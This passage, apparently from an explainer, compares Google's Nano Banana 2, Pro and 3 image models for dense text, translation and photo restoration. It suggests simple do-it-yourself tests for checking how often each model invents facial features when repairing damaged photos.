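The recommendation for dense text is weak. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview* describes Pro as best for complex graphic design and for data visualizations that need accurate text. But in Pro's model card, Google DeepMind lists the same weaknesses with text as it does for Nano Banana 2. Typing a page of small print separately is still safer, and Nano Banana 3's editable text may be a convenient way to do this.

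Nano Banana 3 could soon be the better choice for translation, because Google says it can replace one piece of text and leave everything else unchanged. A designer could run the "Difference" check on a few posters and switch if the results are good.

Photo restoration is the hardest task to choose a version for, because the test results described earlier don't show whether Nano Banana 2 or Pro is better at it. Google knows that people use these models for restoration. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani mention it among the uses of the first Nano Banana that they had enjoyed seeing.

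An archive or family historian can fill part of that gap by taking ten undamaged scans of clear faces, painting a tear or stain over part of each face on a copy in a photo editor, and having each version repair the copies with the same prompt. At 1K, this would cost about two dollars for Nano Banana 2 and Pro together. Comparing the repairs with the original scans would show how often each version invents different features, though it can't show which version will restore a particular damaged face correctly.
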